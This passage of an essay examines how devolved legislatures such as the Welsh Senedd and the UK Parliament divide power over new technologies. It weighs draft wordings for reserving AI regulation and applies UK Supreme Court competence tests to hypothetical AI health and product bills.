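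Westminster has since passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, which relaxed controls on plants and animals whose edited genes could also have arisen through traditional breeding. Its rules on releasing and marketing them apply only in England. The older rules continued to apply in Wales, so the two countries could treat the same edited wheat differently.

The law on oil and gas shows another way of handling a new technique. Fracking, which means pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to release gas or oil, made onshore drilling much more contentious than it had been in 2006. Schedule 7 excluded all oil and gas matters from the Assembly's power over economic development. The present list still reserves oil and gas, except for licences to search for and extract petroleum onshore in Wales.

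The exception covers onshore petroleum however it is extracted and doesn't mention fracking, so the Senedd would not need a new entry if the industry invented another method. It also shows that a parliament can devolve a decision without handing over the revenue, because what companies pay for the licences remains a reserved matter.

Self-driving vehicles needed no change to either list. Both withheld power over the construction and equipment of motor vehicles and their use on roads, along with driver licensing, motor insurance and road traffic offences. These categories were written for cars with human drivers, but they also covered the main questions about self-driving cars. Most of the subject matter of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which set up a system for authorising self-driving vehicles in Great Britain, was therefore under Westminster's control.

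Driverless taxis are harder to assign. The current list of reserved matters has an exception for licensing taxis, private hire vehicles, and their drivers and operators. If a company wanted to run driverless taxis in Cardiff, the safety of the car would be a reserved matter, but the Senedd could make law on who may run a taxi business there. Someone would also have to decide how driver licensing applies to a taxi without a driver.

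### What decided each case

Most of these cases depended on a word with a flexible meaning, the default rule, a treaty power, or an amendment to the list. Several depended on more than one of these.

| Technology | Wording in force when it became an issue | Who settled it | What decided it | Who got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, Canada | "Telegraphs" and a general power (1867) | Privy Council, 1932 | Elastic word and default rule | Centre |
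| Broadcasting, Australia | "Other like services" (1901) | High Court, 1935 | Elastic word | Centre |
| Aviation, Canada | No entry (1867) | Privy Council, 1931; Supreme Court, 1951 | Treaty power, then default rule | Centre |
| Aviation, Australia | No entry (1901) | High Court, 1936; voters, 1937 | Default rule, then treaty power | Shared at first, later the centre |
| Nuclear energy, Germany | No entry (1949) | Federal legislature, 1959 | Amendment | Centre |
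| Gene technology, Germany | No entry (1949) | Federal legislature, 1994 | Amendment | Centre |
| Human gene editing, Wales | "Human genetics" withheld (2006) | UK Parliament, in advance | Elastic word | Centre |
| Modified crops, Wales | Conferred by name (2006), no entry (2018) | UK Parliament | Named entry, then default rule | Wales |
| Onshore petroleum licences, Wales | Oil and gas withheld (2006) | UK Parliament, 2017 | Amendment | Wales |
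| Self-driving vehicles, Wales | Vehicle construction and use withheld (2006 and 2018) | UK Parliament, in advance | Elastic word | Mostly the centre |

The centre eventually won all six federal cases, including those in Australia and Germany, where the default favoured the states. But the default probably matters more than the table implies for technologies that the centre doesn't contest. These six cases are famous because a national government wanted control of the subject enough to go to court or amend the constitution. If a state had regulated a minor invention for fifty years and nobody had objected, there would be no judgment to read.

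The rule for assigning unlisted powers also determines who has to act. In Australia, the Commonwealth had to find a treaty, persuade the states or win a referendum, while a state that opposed national control could wait. In Canada, the province had to defend its law in court. The UK Parliament is in a stronger position than either national government because it can change the Welsh list without asking voters.

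The *Government of Wales Act 2006* reserves international relations but expressly does not reserve observing and implementing international obligations. If the UK joined a treaty on AI, the Senedd could therefore still make the laws needed to carry out its terms in Welsh schools and hospitals. The treaty would not move that power to Westminster in the way that the Paris convention helped to move aviation to Ottawa.

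### Why AI is harder to place

Most of these technologies belonged to one sector. An aeroplane is a means of transport whether it carries passengers or sprays crops, and a nuclear power station is always part of the energy industry. Once a court or parliament had decided who controlled aviation, it had dealt with most of the questions about aircraft. AI is used across many sectors, so deciding who controls transport answers the questions about self-driving cars but not those about chatbots in schools.

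AI resembles the post office's horses in Latham's judgment more than the post itself, because it is a means that many services use. Courts interpreting elastic words are therefore likely to reach several answers about which government may regulate AI, depending on which old word they stretch and which use of AI they apply it to.

The arguments for keeping a technology under one government may not carry over to AI. Dunedin thought it impossible to separate transmitters from receivers, partly because radio signals interfere with one another. A similar argument could support a single set of rules for the developers of frontier models, since an unsafe model could do harm wherever people use it. The argument is much weaker for rules about use, because Wales could keep chatbots out of its primary schools without stopping pupils in England from using them.

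Gene technology is the closest parallel because it is also used in medicine, farming and research. Germany's single entry for gene technology lets the federation write one law covering every use, so nobody has to decide whether a new use counts as health or agriculture. The Welsh approach lets each parliament regulate the uses closest to its other responsibilities, but leaves disputes about uses that fall in between. For example, a gene-edited pig could be farm livestock, which is devolved, or the source of a kidney for a human patient, which is reserved. Creating the pig in a laboratory might also involve procedures on live animals, which are reserved.

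AI is even harder to assign than gene technology, which always involves living things and so touches a narrower range of laws. AI can also be used to write a council's letters or choose which benefit claims to investigate.

AI also changes faster than these legal processes moved. The regulations that Henry broke were fifteen years old when the High Court struck them down, and Germany added nuclear energy to its list three years after the government introduced the bill. Developers now replace their best AI models within months, so a court ruling on an AI law after a similar delay might be considering a kind of system that nobody used any more.

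## Deciding which AI matters to reserve and how to word the entry

A parliament dividing power over AI can write an entry for it now instead of leaving the question to a court years later. But first someone has to decide which AI rules the centre needs to make, and why. The Wales Governance Centre and the Constitution Unit suggest three reasons for keeping a subject at the centre. The state may be unable to function without it, as with defence. The centre may want one set of rules across the country, as with a common energy market. Or a decision made in Wales may directly affect people in England.

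The decision to reserve an AI matter depends on whether the rule is aimed at a model's developer, a product's seller, the sector that uses the product, or the public body that runs it.

### Which level should make which rules

Cross-border harm is the best argument for central control of developers. If a model released under lax Welsh rules helped somebody make a nerve agent, the victims could be in England as easily as in Wales. The argument is much weaker for central control of how hospitals use triage software, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, because a bad Welsh rule would mostly hurt patients in Wales.

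One place's AI rules can also affect people elsewhere. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation website objects that one American state's AI law could deny a product to the whole country, because a developer might have to change the model itself to comply. The post contrasts this with California's ban on selling pork from pigs raised in certain conditions, which did not force farmers elsewhere to change their whole production process. The objection is weaker for Wales, which has only about three million people, so a developer that disliked a Welsh rule could stop offering its model there. That would be bad for Welsh users but would not change the model for anyone else.

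Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and many of them work for the developers. The UK Government's AI Security Institute does this testing, and Wales would struggle to recruit a second team. That is a good reason to have one testing body, though a Welsh law could in principle rely on its results. For triage, the scarce expertise is knowledge of how Welsh emergency departments work, which the Welsh NHS already has.

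The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* makes the market argument by describing an imagined country where the law treats "California bits" differently from "New York bits". It compares this to an Iowa law against 65-foot trucks, which the US Supreme Court struck down in 1981 despite the state's safety concerns. The comparison works for a product sold throughout Britain, such as a tutoring app, because separate Welsh rules would force the firm to build a Welsh version. It works less well for a hospital's instructions to its staff, because the supplier doesn't have to redesign its software if a nurse in Swansea must check the ranking before acting on it.

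The Carnegie Endowment (2025) looked at when US national law had displaced state law and concluded that differences between state laws were not usually enough of a reason on their own. When Congress did remove state rules, it tended to replace them with a national rule.

Treaties can justify central control when they make the national government responsible for what happens. Schedule 7A reserves outer space for this kind of reason. The explanatory notes to the Wales Act 2017 point out that the UK could be liable under international law for damage caused by space activities. A treaty that made the UK liable for damage done by frontier models would justify a similar reservation. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the UK signed in 2024, is mainly about how public authorities use AI. It is a poor reason to take hospitals or schools away from the Senedd, which can already carry out international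 obligations in devolved areas.

The case for sub-national control is strongest where the sub-national government runs the service. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) finds that American states use AI most often in social policy and healthcare, and associates state systems most strongly with risks of social inequity and discrimination. Wales runs its own health and social care. If a triage tool underrated chest pain in women, the Welsh health minister would have to explain it to the Senedd and need the power to change the rules.

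Different rules also allow experiments. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) describes how American states, without a federal statute, have drawn unions, civil society and technical experts into debates about what AI safety means. It also cites a paper by Cooper and Razis, who welcome experiments by states but think a patchwork of rules is far from ideal when what is being regulated crosses state lines. For triage, Wales could require a nurse to check every ranking while England did not, and researchers could compare waiting times and missed emergencies. They could not run the same comparison on a frontier model that its developer releases everywhere on the same day.

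David Rubenstein makes a different argument for state regulation, which the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Call for State Regulation of AI* reports. He thinks a decentralised system is more resilient to institutional failure and to regulatory capture, when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. This supports giving states some power even over developers. But his longer article, *Federalism & Algorithms*, leaves open whether the resulting patchwork of state laws is desirable.

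On balance, central government has the better claim to make rules for frontier developers, and usually for products sold across the country. The government that runs a sector has the better claim to make rules about using AI in it. When a public body uses AI itself, it should generally follow the rules of the government it answers to, so a Jobcentre in Cardiff would follow Westminster's rules and a nearby hospital would follow the Senedd's.

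### How the wording of an entry ages

Schedule 7A to the *Government of Wales Act 2006* uses several drafting techniques that could be adapted for AI. Some handle unforeseen developments better than others.

The simplest way to word the entry is to use a broad, undefined term. The whole of paragraph 84 is "Internet services". According to the explanatory notes, its purpose is to keep the same framework throughout the UK, and it could easily cover a chatbot that people reach through a browser. But if a hospital moved its triage software from its own computers to a supplier's cloud, a lawyer could argue that the software had become an internet service and that Welsh rules about it were invalid, even though nothing had changed for the patients. A court might well reject the argument, but it would find little guidance in paragraph 84.

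Paragraph 191 is broader still, because it reserves "activities connected with outer space". Its background in licensing and international liability helps to limit it. A Welsh law on rocket launches would plainly be outside the Senedd's powers, but a law on farm inspectors' use of software that finds slurry spills in satellite pictures probably would not be. Open terms rarely need updating, but somebody has to work out their limits.

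An entry can also reserve the "subject-matter" of a named Act. Paragraph 45, for example, reserves the subject-matter of the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Under paragraph 200, such references mean the Act as it stood on 1 April 2018, including any provisions not yet in force. According to the notes, the aim was to stop later amendments from disturbing the devolution settlement. Without paragraph 200, Westminster might have been able to expand the reserved list by adding a new part to an Act already named in it.

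A reservation defined by the fixed text of an Act can still cover new facts. Paragraph 155 defines a reservation this way, using Part 1 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which protects workers and other people from risks arising from work. If an AI-controlled warehouse robot crushed someone's hand next year, the accident would fall within that subject, although nobody was thinking of such robots in 1974. But if Parliament amended the Act next year to regulate how AI companies protect their models from theft, the new rules would not become part of the reservation.

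An entry that names an Act can also go out of date when Parliament replaces the Act. The *Scotland Act 1998* reserved the subject-matter of the Data Protection Act 1998 and of a 1995 European directive. Parliament replaced the 1998 data protection law in 2018, but Scotland's list of reserved matters still named it in October 2020. In 2015, the Wales Governance Centre and the Constitution Unit had warned that such a list might eventually contain the only surviving reference to a repealed provision. They added that the courts had never looked closely at how to identify the subject-matter of a complicated Act. The Welsh entry is "Protection of personal data", which didn't need rewriting when the law changed.

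The employment reservation in paragraph 141 combines the two techniques. It starts with the broad words "Employment rights and duties and industrial relations" and adds "including the subject-matter of" seventeen named laws or parts of laws. These give a court clear examples, and the broad words still apply even if Parliament repeals all the named laws.

#### Product standards before and after 2020

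Paragraph 77 shows how an entry can stop keeping up with new standards. It originally reserved product standards that EU law required. As the UK stopped following EU rules, Parliament rewrote it to cover the subject-matter of the standards in force immediately before the end of 2020. A memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly (2025) describes the same wording, with the same cut-off date, in Northern Ireland's list.

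The EU's AI Act dates from 2024, so its product rules came too late to fall under paragraph 77. But a new product can fall within the subject of an old standard. The EU's rules on medical devices already covered some software before 2021, so paragraph 77 could well apply to the design of a triage tool.

Paragraph 79 reserves "Product safety and liability" with no date attached, so it can cover AI safety standards that paragraph 77 misses. It may not cover standards about anything other than safety. In September 2024 the Welsh Government examined a UK bill partly meant to help product law keep pace with AI. The government's *Legislative Consent Memorandum Product Regulation and Metrology Bill* argued that a product's efficiency or effectiveness is not an essential part of product safety. No entry in Schedule 7A mentions the efficiency or effectiveness of products, and the Welsh Government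 thought they more likely belonged to economic development, which is devolved.

The UK Government expected to use the vast majority of the bill's powers for reserved matters, but accepted that some uses might go further. The Parallel Parliament (2025) record of a Commons debate describes an amendment that requires UK ministers to get the devolved governments' consent when product regulations cover devolved matters.

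The Welsh Government's distinction between effectiveness and safety is hard to apply to some kinds of AI. A triage tool that puts a stroke patient at the back of the queue is both ineffective and unsafe, although translation software that produces clumsy Welsh may be ineffective without being unsafe.

#### Numbers in a list of powers

Schedule 7A also contains numerical thresholds, which are the nearest precedent for a limit on computing power. The reservation for carrying dangerous goods defines radioactive material as anything with more than 0.1 kilobecquerels of radioactivity per kilogram. A UK minister can replace that figure with another, up to 70, without a new Act.

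The gambling reservation also uses a threshold, with an exception that gives the Senedd some control over machines that charge more than £10 a play. As prices rise, £10 will buy less, so the exception could gradually cover machines that are cheaper in real terms. An AI threshold would have a similar problem, but the change would be much faster.

### Four draft reservations for AI

Suppose the UK Parliament is choosing between four versions of the reserved list, one with no AI entry and three that each add one. The Artificial Intelligence Act 2027 is imaginary. The table shows whether the Senedd could make rules for the use of a triage tool in hospitals, and whether it could require developers to test a frontier model before releasing it in Wales. It assumes that the Senedd's law passes every other test.

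| Draft reservation | Could the Senedd regulate hospitals' use of the triage tool? | Could it require tests on the frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI entry | Yes | Unclear |
| "Artificial intelligence" | No | No |
| "The development and release of general-purpose AI models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations" | Yes | No, if the model is above the threshold |
| "The subject-matter of the Artificial Intelligence Act 2027" | Depends on the Act | Depends on the Act |

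#### No AI entry

This option works quite well for hospitals. A rule that a nurse must check the tool's ranking is about running health services, which the list does not reserve. The software's safety as a product would remain reserved to Westminster under paragraph 79.

Relying on the existing reservations works badly for frontier models, because the Senedd's power would depend on wording written for other subjects. If a company rents access to a model online, a court would have to decide whether the model is a product. Paragraph 73 reserves the safety of services supplied to consumers, but many of the model's customers are businesses. A test for whether the model can help people make biological weapons might relate to national security or weapons control, which are both reserved, but a duty to report other serious incidents might not. The existing entries would be too narrow for a government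 that wanted all the rules for developers in one place.

There is still a case for waiting. The Institute for Law & AI has published an argument that the United States should divide authority over AI over several years, displacing fairly narrow categories of state law as the need arises. On this account, the country has never settled who regulates an important emerging technology in any other way. The UK could do something similar by leaving AI off the list of reserved matters until a Welsh law caused a real problem. But a problem with a frontier model might be too serious to wait for.

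#### Reserving "artificial intelligence"

A reservation for "artificial intelligence" would need a definition, and existing laws define the term differently. UK regulations of 2021, which require companies to notify the government of certain takeovers, define AI partly by whether it interprets data in a way designed to approximate "cognitive abilities". The definition in the EU's AI Act depends on whether a system infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and is not meant to cover software that only follows rules people have written.

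Many hospitals assess patients by adding up points for pulse, temperature and other measurements. Both definitions would probably exclude a spreadsheet that added up these points but cover a triage tool that had learned from past patients' records. The Senedd could then regulate the spreadsheet but not the tool that replaced it, even if both ranked the same patients for the same nurses.

A wider definition creates the opposite problem. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause, section 43201(c), that would have suspended state AI laws for ten years. The clause, which the Senate later removed, also covered "automated decision systems", a term that included statistical software that produces a score, so it could have applied to the spreadsheet as well. Hung (2026) discusses the clause's "definitional ambiguities" and which AI systems it covered.

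Even a perfect definition would leave the entry too wide. When the UK Government proposed reserving the whole of civil and criminal law, the Wales Governance Centre and the Constitution Unit objected that these were "mechanisms" for carrying out policy, not simply topics. They gave the example of Northern Ireland, where criminal law was once reserved and the Assembly needed a UK minister's consent to attach criminal penalties even to parking rules.

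AI is becoming a mechanism in much the same sense. If the Welsh NHS used it to rank patients, book operations and read scans, a reservation for AI could obstruct ordinary health laws. The entry would also cover more of what hospitals do each year, without anyone amending it.

Drafters could reduce the damage with an exception. The equal opportunities reservation has one for the functions of devolved Welsh authorities, the public bodies that mainly carry out devolved work in Wales. A similar exception for AI would let the Senedd regulate the triage tool in an NHS hospital, but not in a private one. It would not override other reservations, because paragraph 14 limits each exception to its own section of the list. A Welsh rule about the tool's patient data could still fail under the personal data reservation.

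#### Reserving models above a threshold

This draft most closely follows the argument for central control of developers. Most hospital software needs far less computing power than a frontier model, so a triage tool would normally stay below the threshold. Even if its supplier built it on a frontier model, a hospital using the tool would not be developing or releasing that model.

The supplier's position is less clear, because it might retrain the frontier model on patient records. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The UK entry could include a similar rule about what counts as development.

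The compute threshold is harder to get right. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10²⁶, ten times as many, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. A model between the two figures would fall within the AI reservation if the UK copied the EU, but not if it copied California.

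Either number could soon make the reservation cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. As chips improve, companies will be able to use 10²⁶ operations to train models that are no longer among the most capable. Another developer might reach a dangerous level of capability with fewer operations, for example by training its model on a stronger model's answers.

The definition of radioactive material suggests a partial solution: let a minister change the threshold within limits. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a similar power, and California's law requires a state department to recommend updates every year. For the Senedd, the important limit would be a minimum, because without one a UK minister could set the threshold so low that the reservation covered the triage tool's own small model.

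A capability threshold would fit the danger better. The entry might cover models that can give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, however much computing went into them. But legislators need to know whether they have power when they pass a law, and a model's capabilities may become known only after testing or release. Parliament could ask a regulator to publish a list of the models covered. That would be clearer, but a UK regulator would then be deciding how far the Senedd's powers went.

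#### Reserving the subject-matter of an AI Act

This draft avoids defining AI in the devolution statute, but someone still has to decide what the named Act is about. If the Act covered only the testing of frontier models, hospitals would be largely unaffected. The EU's AI Act, however, lists emergency patient triage systems among its high-risk uses. If the UK copied that list into its own Act, the reservation could remove triage from the Senedd's powers, even if the ministers who drafted the reservation mainly had Californian AI laboratories in mind.

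Under paragraph 200 as it stands, the reservation would refer to the 2027 Act as it had effect on 1 April 2018, nine years before the Act existed, so the drafters would have to give the entry its own date. Scotland's list already does this for a law on political parties and elections, which it refers to as it stood when the Scotland Act 2016 received Royal Assent, the final step in making an Act.

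Like others of its kind, the entry could then apply to new facts within its original subject. A duty to test models before release, for example, could cover a new type of model in 2030. But if Parliament amended the Act that year to deal with an entirely different AI problem, the reservation would not expand to cover it. Drafters could write "as amended from time to time", but Westminster could then shrink the Senedd's powers by amending an ordinary AI law, which paragraph 200 was written to prevent.

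The threshold entry seems the best of the four for a government that wants to control frontier development and leave hospitals to Wales. The Wales Governance Centre and the Constitution Unit proposed that a reservation should go no further than its purpose requires, and this entry comes closest to meeting that test. But its wording would need revising soonest, so it would be a poor choice without a reliable way to change the threshold.

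### Writing the same division into a conferred list

Under conferred powers, a list that did not mention AI would let the sub-national legislature regulate it only through subjects such as health. To reproduce the division in the threshold draft, a parliament would have to confer AI by name and then take the frontier models back:

> **Artificial intelligence**
>
> Artificial intelligence, including its use in any business, profession or public service.
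>
> *Exception:* The development and release of general-purpose AI models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Conferring power over a technology by name would not be new, since the old Welsh list included genetically modified organisms. But an entry for AI in Schedule 7 would have given the Assembly less power than it appears to. The Senedd's copy of that list shows exceptions, such as one for product safety, that would still have applied, so the Assembly could not have set a safety standard for an AI product. To give it that power, a drafter would have had to change those exceptions too.

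The other drafts also have equivalents under a conferred-powers model. The equivalent of reserving all of AI is a conferred list with the exception "Artificial intelligence". In Schedule 7, that exception would have stopped the Assembly from regulating the triage tool as a health matter. The equivalent of the named-Act draft is a list that confers AI except for the subject-matter of the 2027 Act. That list would also need its own rule about which version of the Act counted.

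The type of list also determines which level of government loses power if the legal definition of AI goes out of date. Suppose engineers invent a system that everyone calls AI but that falls outside the definition. On a reserved list with an entry for "artificial intelligence", the centre would lose its exclusive control over the system unless another reservation applied. On the conferred list above, the sub-national legislature would lose its general power over the system and would have to go back to regulating it through its powers over hospitals, schools and farms.

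## Checking whether a law is within a devolved legislature's powers

Even when Parliament words a list carefully, someone must still compare it with each bill. Arguments about which government would regulate AI better don't count at this stage. In the UK Supreme Court's *Local Government Byelaws (Wales) Bill 2012* (2012), Lord Hope explained that Parliament has already divided power between Cardiff and Westminster, and that judges apply its rules as they would those in any other statute, rather than choosing between the two themselves.

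A legal adviser checks a bill one provision at a time, because a Welsh Act is invalid only "so far as" a provision is outside the legislature's competence. In a bill on AI in hospitals, for example, the clause about suppliers could be invalid while the clause about nurses remained valid.

Section 108 of the Government of Wales Act 2006 contained the test for the old list, and section 108A contains the test for the present one. Both tests depend on whether a provision "relates to" something on the list. The courts decide this from the provision's purpose, "having regard (among other things) to its effect in all the circumstances".

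### The test under conferred powers

Lord Mance set out the main parts of section 108 in the UK Supreme Court's *Recovery of Medical Costs for Asbestos Diseases (Wales) Bill* (2015), usually called the Asbestos case. An adviser would have asked these questions in order:

1. Does the provision relate to "one or more of the subjects listed" in Schedule 7?
2. Does it fall within an exception anywhere in the list?
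3. If it fails on either point, does it support another provision that is valid? The Assembly could still pass it if it enforced the valid provision, helped to make it effective, or was "incidental to, or consequential on" it.
4. Does it break any of the general limits, such as those protecting human rights and the functions of UK ministers?

Lawyers call a supporting provision "ancillary". The byelaws case and the Asbestos case show how close the support has to be.

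The byelaws bill was the first the Assembly passed after gaining wider powers in 2011. Councils needed a minister to confirm some of their byelaws, on subjects such as swimming baths and mortuaries. Either the Welsh ministers or the Secretary of State could do this, though in practice the Welsh ministers always had. The bill ended the need for confirmation for a list of these byelaws. Under the 2006 Act, the Assembly could remove a UK minister's existing function only with consent, or if the removal was incidental to, or consequential on, something else in the bill.

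The judges unanimously upheld the bill. Ending the Welsh ministers' role would have been pointless if the Secretary of State had kept hers, so removing her role followed from the bill's main purpose. Lord Hope said the result would have been different if the removal had served "an end and purpose of its own".

Another clause let the Welsh ministers add byelaws to the list, apparently without limit. The judges read it as covering only additions that the Assembly could have made itself. Section 154 of the 2006 Act requires such a narrow reading where that would keep a provision within competence. The same rule might help an AI bill that used a loose phrase such as "any automated system", provided the bill's other wording left room for a narrower meaning.

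The failed asbestos bill would have made anyone who compensated an asbestos victim, typically a former employer, also pay for the victim's NHS treatment. The employer's insurer would have had to cover the new charge, even under a policy issued decades earlier. The Welsh Government's law officer defended the bill by relying on a phrase in the health heading of Schedule 7, "Organisation and funding of national health service".

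Mance, writing for three of the five judges, was willing to assume that this phrase covered some charges, such as those for prescriptions, where patients use the service they help to fund. But an employer who compensated a former worker had no direct legal connection with the NHS. If raising money for the NHS were enough, he saw no real limit on whom the Assembly could charge.

The insurance clause did not qualify as an ancillary provision either, because it dealt with a separate relationship, between employers and their insurers, and raised its own issues of principle. Davidson (2015), in *Case Comment*, notes that Lord Thomas and Lady Hale agreed with the result for narrower reasons. On Lord Mance's reasoning, the Assembly probably could not have used its power over NHS funding to charge AI companies for treating patients harmed by their software.

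### The test under reserved powers

Under section 108A of the *Government of Wales Act 2006*, each provision has to pass five tests:

1. It must extend only to England and Wales, which share a legal system.
2. It must apply only in relation to Wales, although an ancillary provision can reach further if necessary.
3. It must not relate to a reserved matter in Schedule 7A.
4. It must not break the restrictions in Schedule 7B.
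5. It must be compatible with the "Convention rights", which come from the European Convention on Human Rights.

The original version of section 108A also required compatibility with EU law, but the current text does not.

Extent and application are easy to confuse. An Act extends to the legal system it forms part of and applies to the people and activities it governs. A Welsh Act can therefore be part of the law of England and Wales while governing only what happens in Wales.

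The exception for ancillary provisions could matter a good deal for AI because the companies are often based elsewhere. Suppose the Senedd barred Welsh schools from using the Manchester firm's homework chatbot until inspectors had seen its test results. A clause ordering the firm to hand over the results would affect a business in England, but could be valid if it required no more than the inspectors needed. The UK Government's *Devolution Guidance Note* for its departments gives the similar example of a Welsh funding body with powers over Welsh universities' campuses in England.

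#### What "relates to" means

Mance saw no reason to give "relates to" different meanings under the two models. Under both, a weak connection with a listed subject or matter is not enough. This strict test limited what a legislature could do under conferred powers, because a law had to relate to a listed subject to be valid, but it protects laws under reserved powers, where relating to a listed matter makes a law invalid.

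As the House of Lords Constitution Committee warned, a provision with two purposes is now outside the legislature's powers if one of them relates to a reserved matter. The only exception, according to a remark by Lord Hope quoted in the guidance note, is when the reserved purpose is shown to be "consequential and thus of no real significance".

The main authorities on reserved lists come from Scotland, whose devolution Act uses the same purpose test. The UK Supreme Court case *Martin v Her Majesty's Advocate* (2010), usually known as *Martin v Most*, arose after sheriffs, who are Scottish judges, jailed Sean Martin and Ross Miller for more than six months each for driving while disqualified. Six months had been the most a sheriff could impose in a summary trial, which has no jury, until a Scottish Act of 2007 raised the limit to twelve. A court could already impose twelve months under the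 more serious procedure.

The two drivers argued that the Scottish Parliament had changed reserved road traffic law. All five judges accepted that the new limit did not relate to a reserved matter, because its purpose was to relieve pressure on the higher courts. Lord Walker said that "relates to" meant "more than a loose or consequential connection", and later judgments, including the one on asbestos, adopted his phrase.

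The judges then split three to two over whether the Act had altered a rule specific to road traffic law. The majority thought it had altered a rule of criminal procedure. Lord Rodger, dissenting, thought Parliament had chosen the six-month limit for that particular offence. A law with an acceptable purpose can therefore still fail because of the existing rule it changes.

The UK Supreme Court's *Imperial Tobacco Limited v The Lord Advocate (Scotland)* (2012) is closer to the problems of AI. A Scottish Act of 2010 banned shops from displaying tobacco and banned cigarette vending machines. Imperial Tobacco argued that both bans related to product safety and the sale of goods to consumers, which are reserved matters. The judges unanimously disagreed because the purpose of the bans was to reduce smoking, and they neither set safety standards for making or selling cigarettes nor protected customers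 from unfair trading. So a law that discourages people from using a dangerous product is not necessarily about product safety.

Ten years later, the same test stopped a draft Scottish bill for an independence referendum, in the UK Supreme Court's *Reference by the Lord Advocate of devolution issues* (2022). Scotland's reserved matters include the UK Parliament and the Union with England. The referendum would have been advisory, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Supreme Court rules Holyrood does not have competence to legislate*, so a vote for independence would not have ended the Union by itself.

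The judges nevertheless held unanimously that the bill related to reserved matters. They considered its practical effects as well as its legal ones, and a lawful vote on independence would have had important political consequences for the Union. An AI law also cannot avoid a reservation merely by being voluntary. If the Senedd created an optional safety rating for AI products, a court could consider that shops might refuse to stock low-scoring products.

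### The same AI duty as a health law and a product law

Suppose a Senedd Act forbids anyone in Wales from using software to read breast scans until someone has tested the software on scans from Welsh patients. The table shows two imaginary bills that contain this duty in identical words.

| | Breast Screening Bill | AI Products Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Problem described in the consultation paper | Clinics miss too many cancers | Suppliers sell poorly tested software |
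| Other contents of the bill | Staffing and waiting times at clinics | Safety certificates for many kinds of AI |
| Who pays the penalty | The clinic | The supplier |
| Likely purpose of the duty | Better health care | Product safety |
| Likely result under the present list | Within competence | Outside competence |

The old list would probably have given the same results. Health was a conferred subject and product safety was an exception, and section 108 applied the purpose test to exceptions as well as to subjects.

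The health version is still riskier than the tobacco bans. A display ban does not make cigarettes safer, but a test for missed cancers looks rather like a safety standard for software. If a court found that the duty had both a health purpose and a product safety purpose, the Senedd would have to show that the product safety purpose was merely consequential. The best evidence would be that the test measured how well a clinic served its own patients. A test that any supplier could pass once for the whole British market would be harder to defend as a health measure.

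The UK Government's guidance is fairly permissive. It suggests that a law requiring tenants to insure their homes could relate to housing, because its purpose would be to protect the quality of Welsh housing. It also says that a duty on schools to share information, as part of a wider plan to improve education, would not relate to the reservation for personal data. By the same reasoning, the Breast Screening Bill could require clinics to share scans with the people testing the software. Law Wales likewise explains that a provision does not relate to a reserved matter merely because it refers to that matter or has an incidental effect on it.

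### Can ministers choose the right label?

Careful labelling seems to help a bill pass the purpose test. The guidance note says that a Green or White Paper, in which a government sets out its plans, may give the clearest indication of a provision's purpose, but the government defending the bill wrote that paper. Ministers whose real aim was to regulate AI suppliers could therefore put the testing duty in a health bill and publish a consultation paper about patients' concerns.

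Courts examine a law's effects as well as its purpose. The guidance warns that it is "not sufficient simply to assert" a purpose. An adviser also has to consider how the provision is drafted, what it does, the situation it is meant to address and the rest of the bill. A clause's purpose may differ from that of the bill around it, so a clause about suppliers is not a health measure merely because the clauses before and after it are about nurses.

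The asbestos bill shows that a bill's stated purpose may not be enough to bring it within a legislature's powers. One section required the Welsh ministers to consider the "desirability" of spending the money on asbestos-related diseases. Mance pointed out that this did not guarantee any extra treatment, and said the bill would in reality rewrite the law on wrongdoers' liability.

Mance also refused to consider whether the Assembly could have reached a similar result by another route. Supporters of the bill had suggested that the Assembly could have charged patients for their treatment and left them to recover the cost from their employers. He replied that competence depends on what a bill does, and that nobody would seriously have proposed charging the victims.

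Looking at a law's effects does not remove the problem, though. The NHS runs breast screening in Wales, so a rule about which software its clinics may use could reduce a supplier's sales nearly as much as a ban on selling the software. That effect alone would not make the rule a product law. The tobacco bans were meant to reduce sales, and they survived legal challenge because reducing sales was a way of protecting health. In practice, a law's effects are mostly evidence of whether its stated purpose is believable. A well-chosen label may decide a close case, but it is unlikely to bring a health bill within the legislature's powers if the bill consists mainly of rules for suppliers.

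### Liability, offences and the other limits in Schedule 7B

A provision that relates to no reserved matter can still be outside the legislature's powers because of Schedule 7B. This matters for AI laws because a duty may achieve little if nobody can sue or prosecute the person who breaks it.

The schedule protects the existing law on reserved matters, including judge-made law. The Senedd can change that law only through an ancillary provision, and only as far as the main provision requires. For example, it might adjust a data protection rule so that clinics could send scans to a testing centre, but it could not relax the rule for everyone who wants to train medical AI.

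#### Private law

Private law governs claims between people or organisations. The schedule defines it by a list of subjects that includes contract, property, trusts and tort (the law on compensation for wrongs such as negligence). The Senedd can change private law only if the change has a further purpose that does not relate to a reserved matter.

The Senedd could therefore change private law to let a patient sue a clinic that used untested software, because the purpose would be to improve the health service. For the same reason, it could probably also cancel any term in a clinic's contract that stopped the clinic from publishing its test results.

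A general Act making companies liable for all harm caused by their AI would be much harder to justify. A court might find that its only purpose was to rewrite the law of tort. If the Act covered defective products, it would also conflict with the reservation for product liability. Wales can therefore create liability for misusing AI in a devolved service more easily than liability for supplying a defective AI system.

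#### Criminal law

The Senedd can create criminal offences to enforce its own laws. It could make it an offence for a clinic to use untested software, punishable by a fine. But it cannot create or change the most serious offences against the person, or any offence in certain other categories, including sexual offences and offences relating to suicide. Sexual offences cover indecent and pornographic images, so the Senedd could not create its own offence of producing sexual deepfakes. The suicide category would probably prevent it from making it a crime to supply a chatbot that encourages people to kill themselves.

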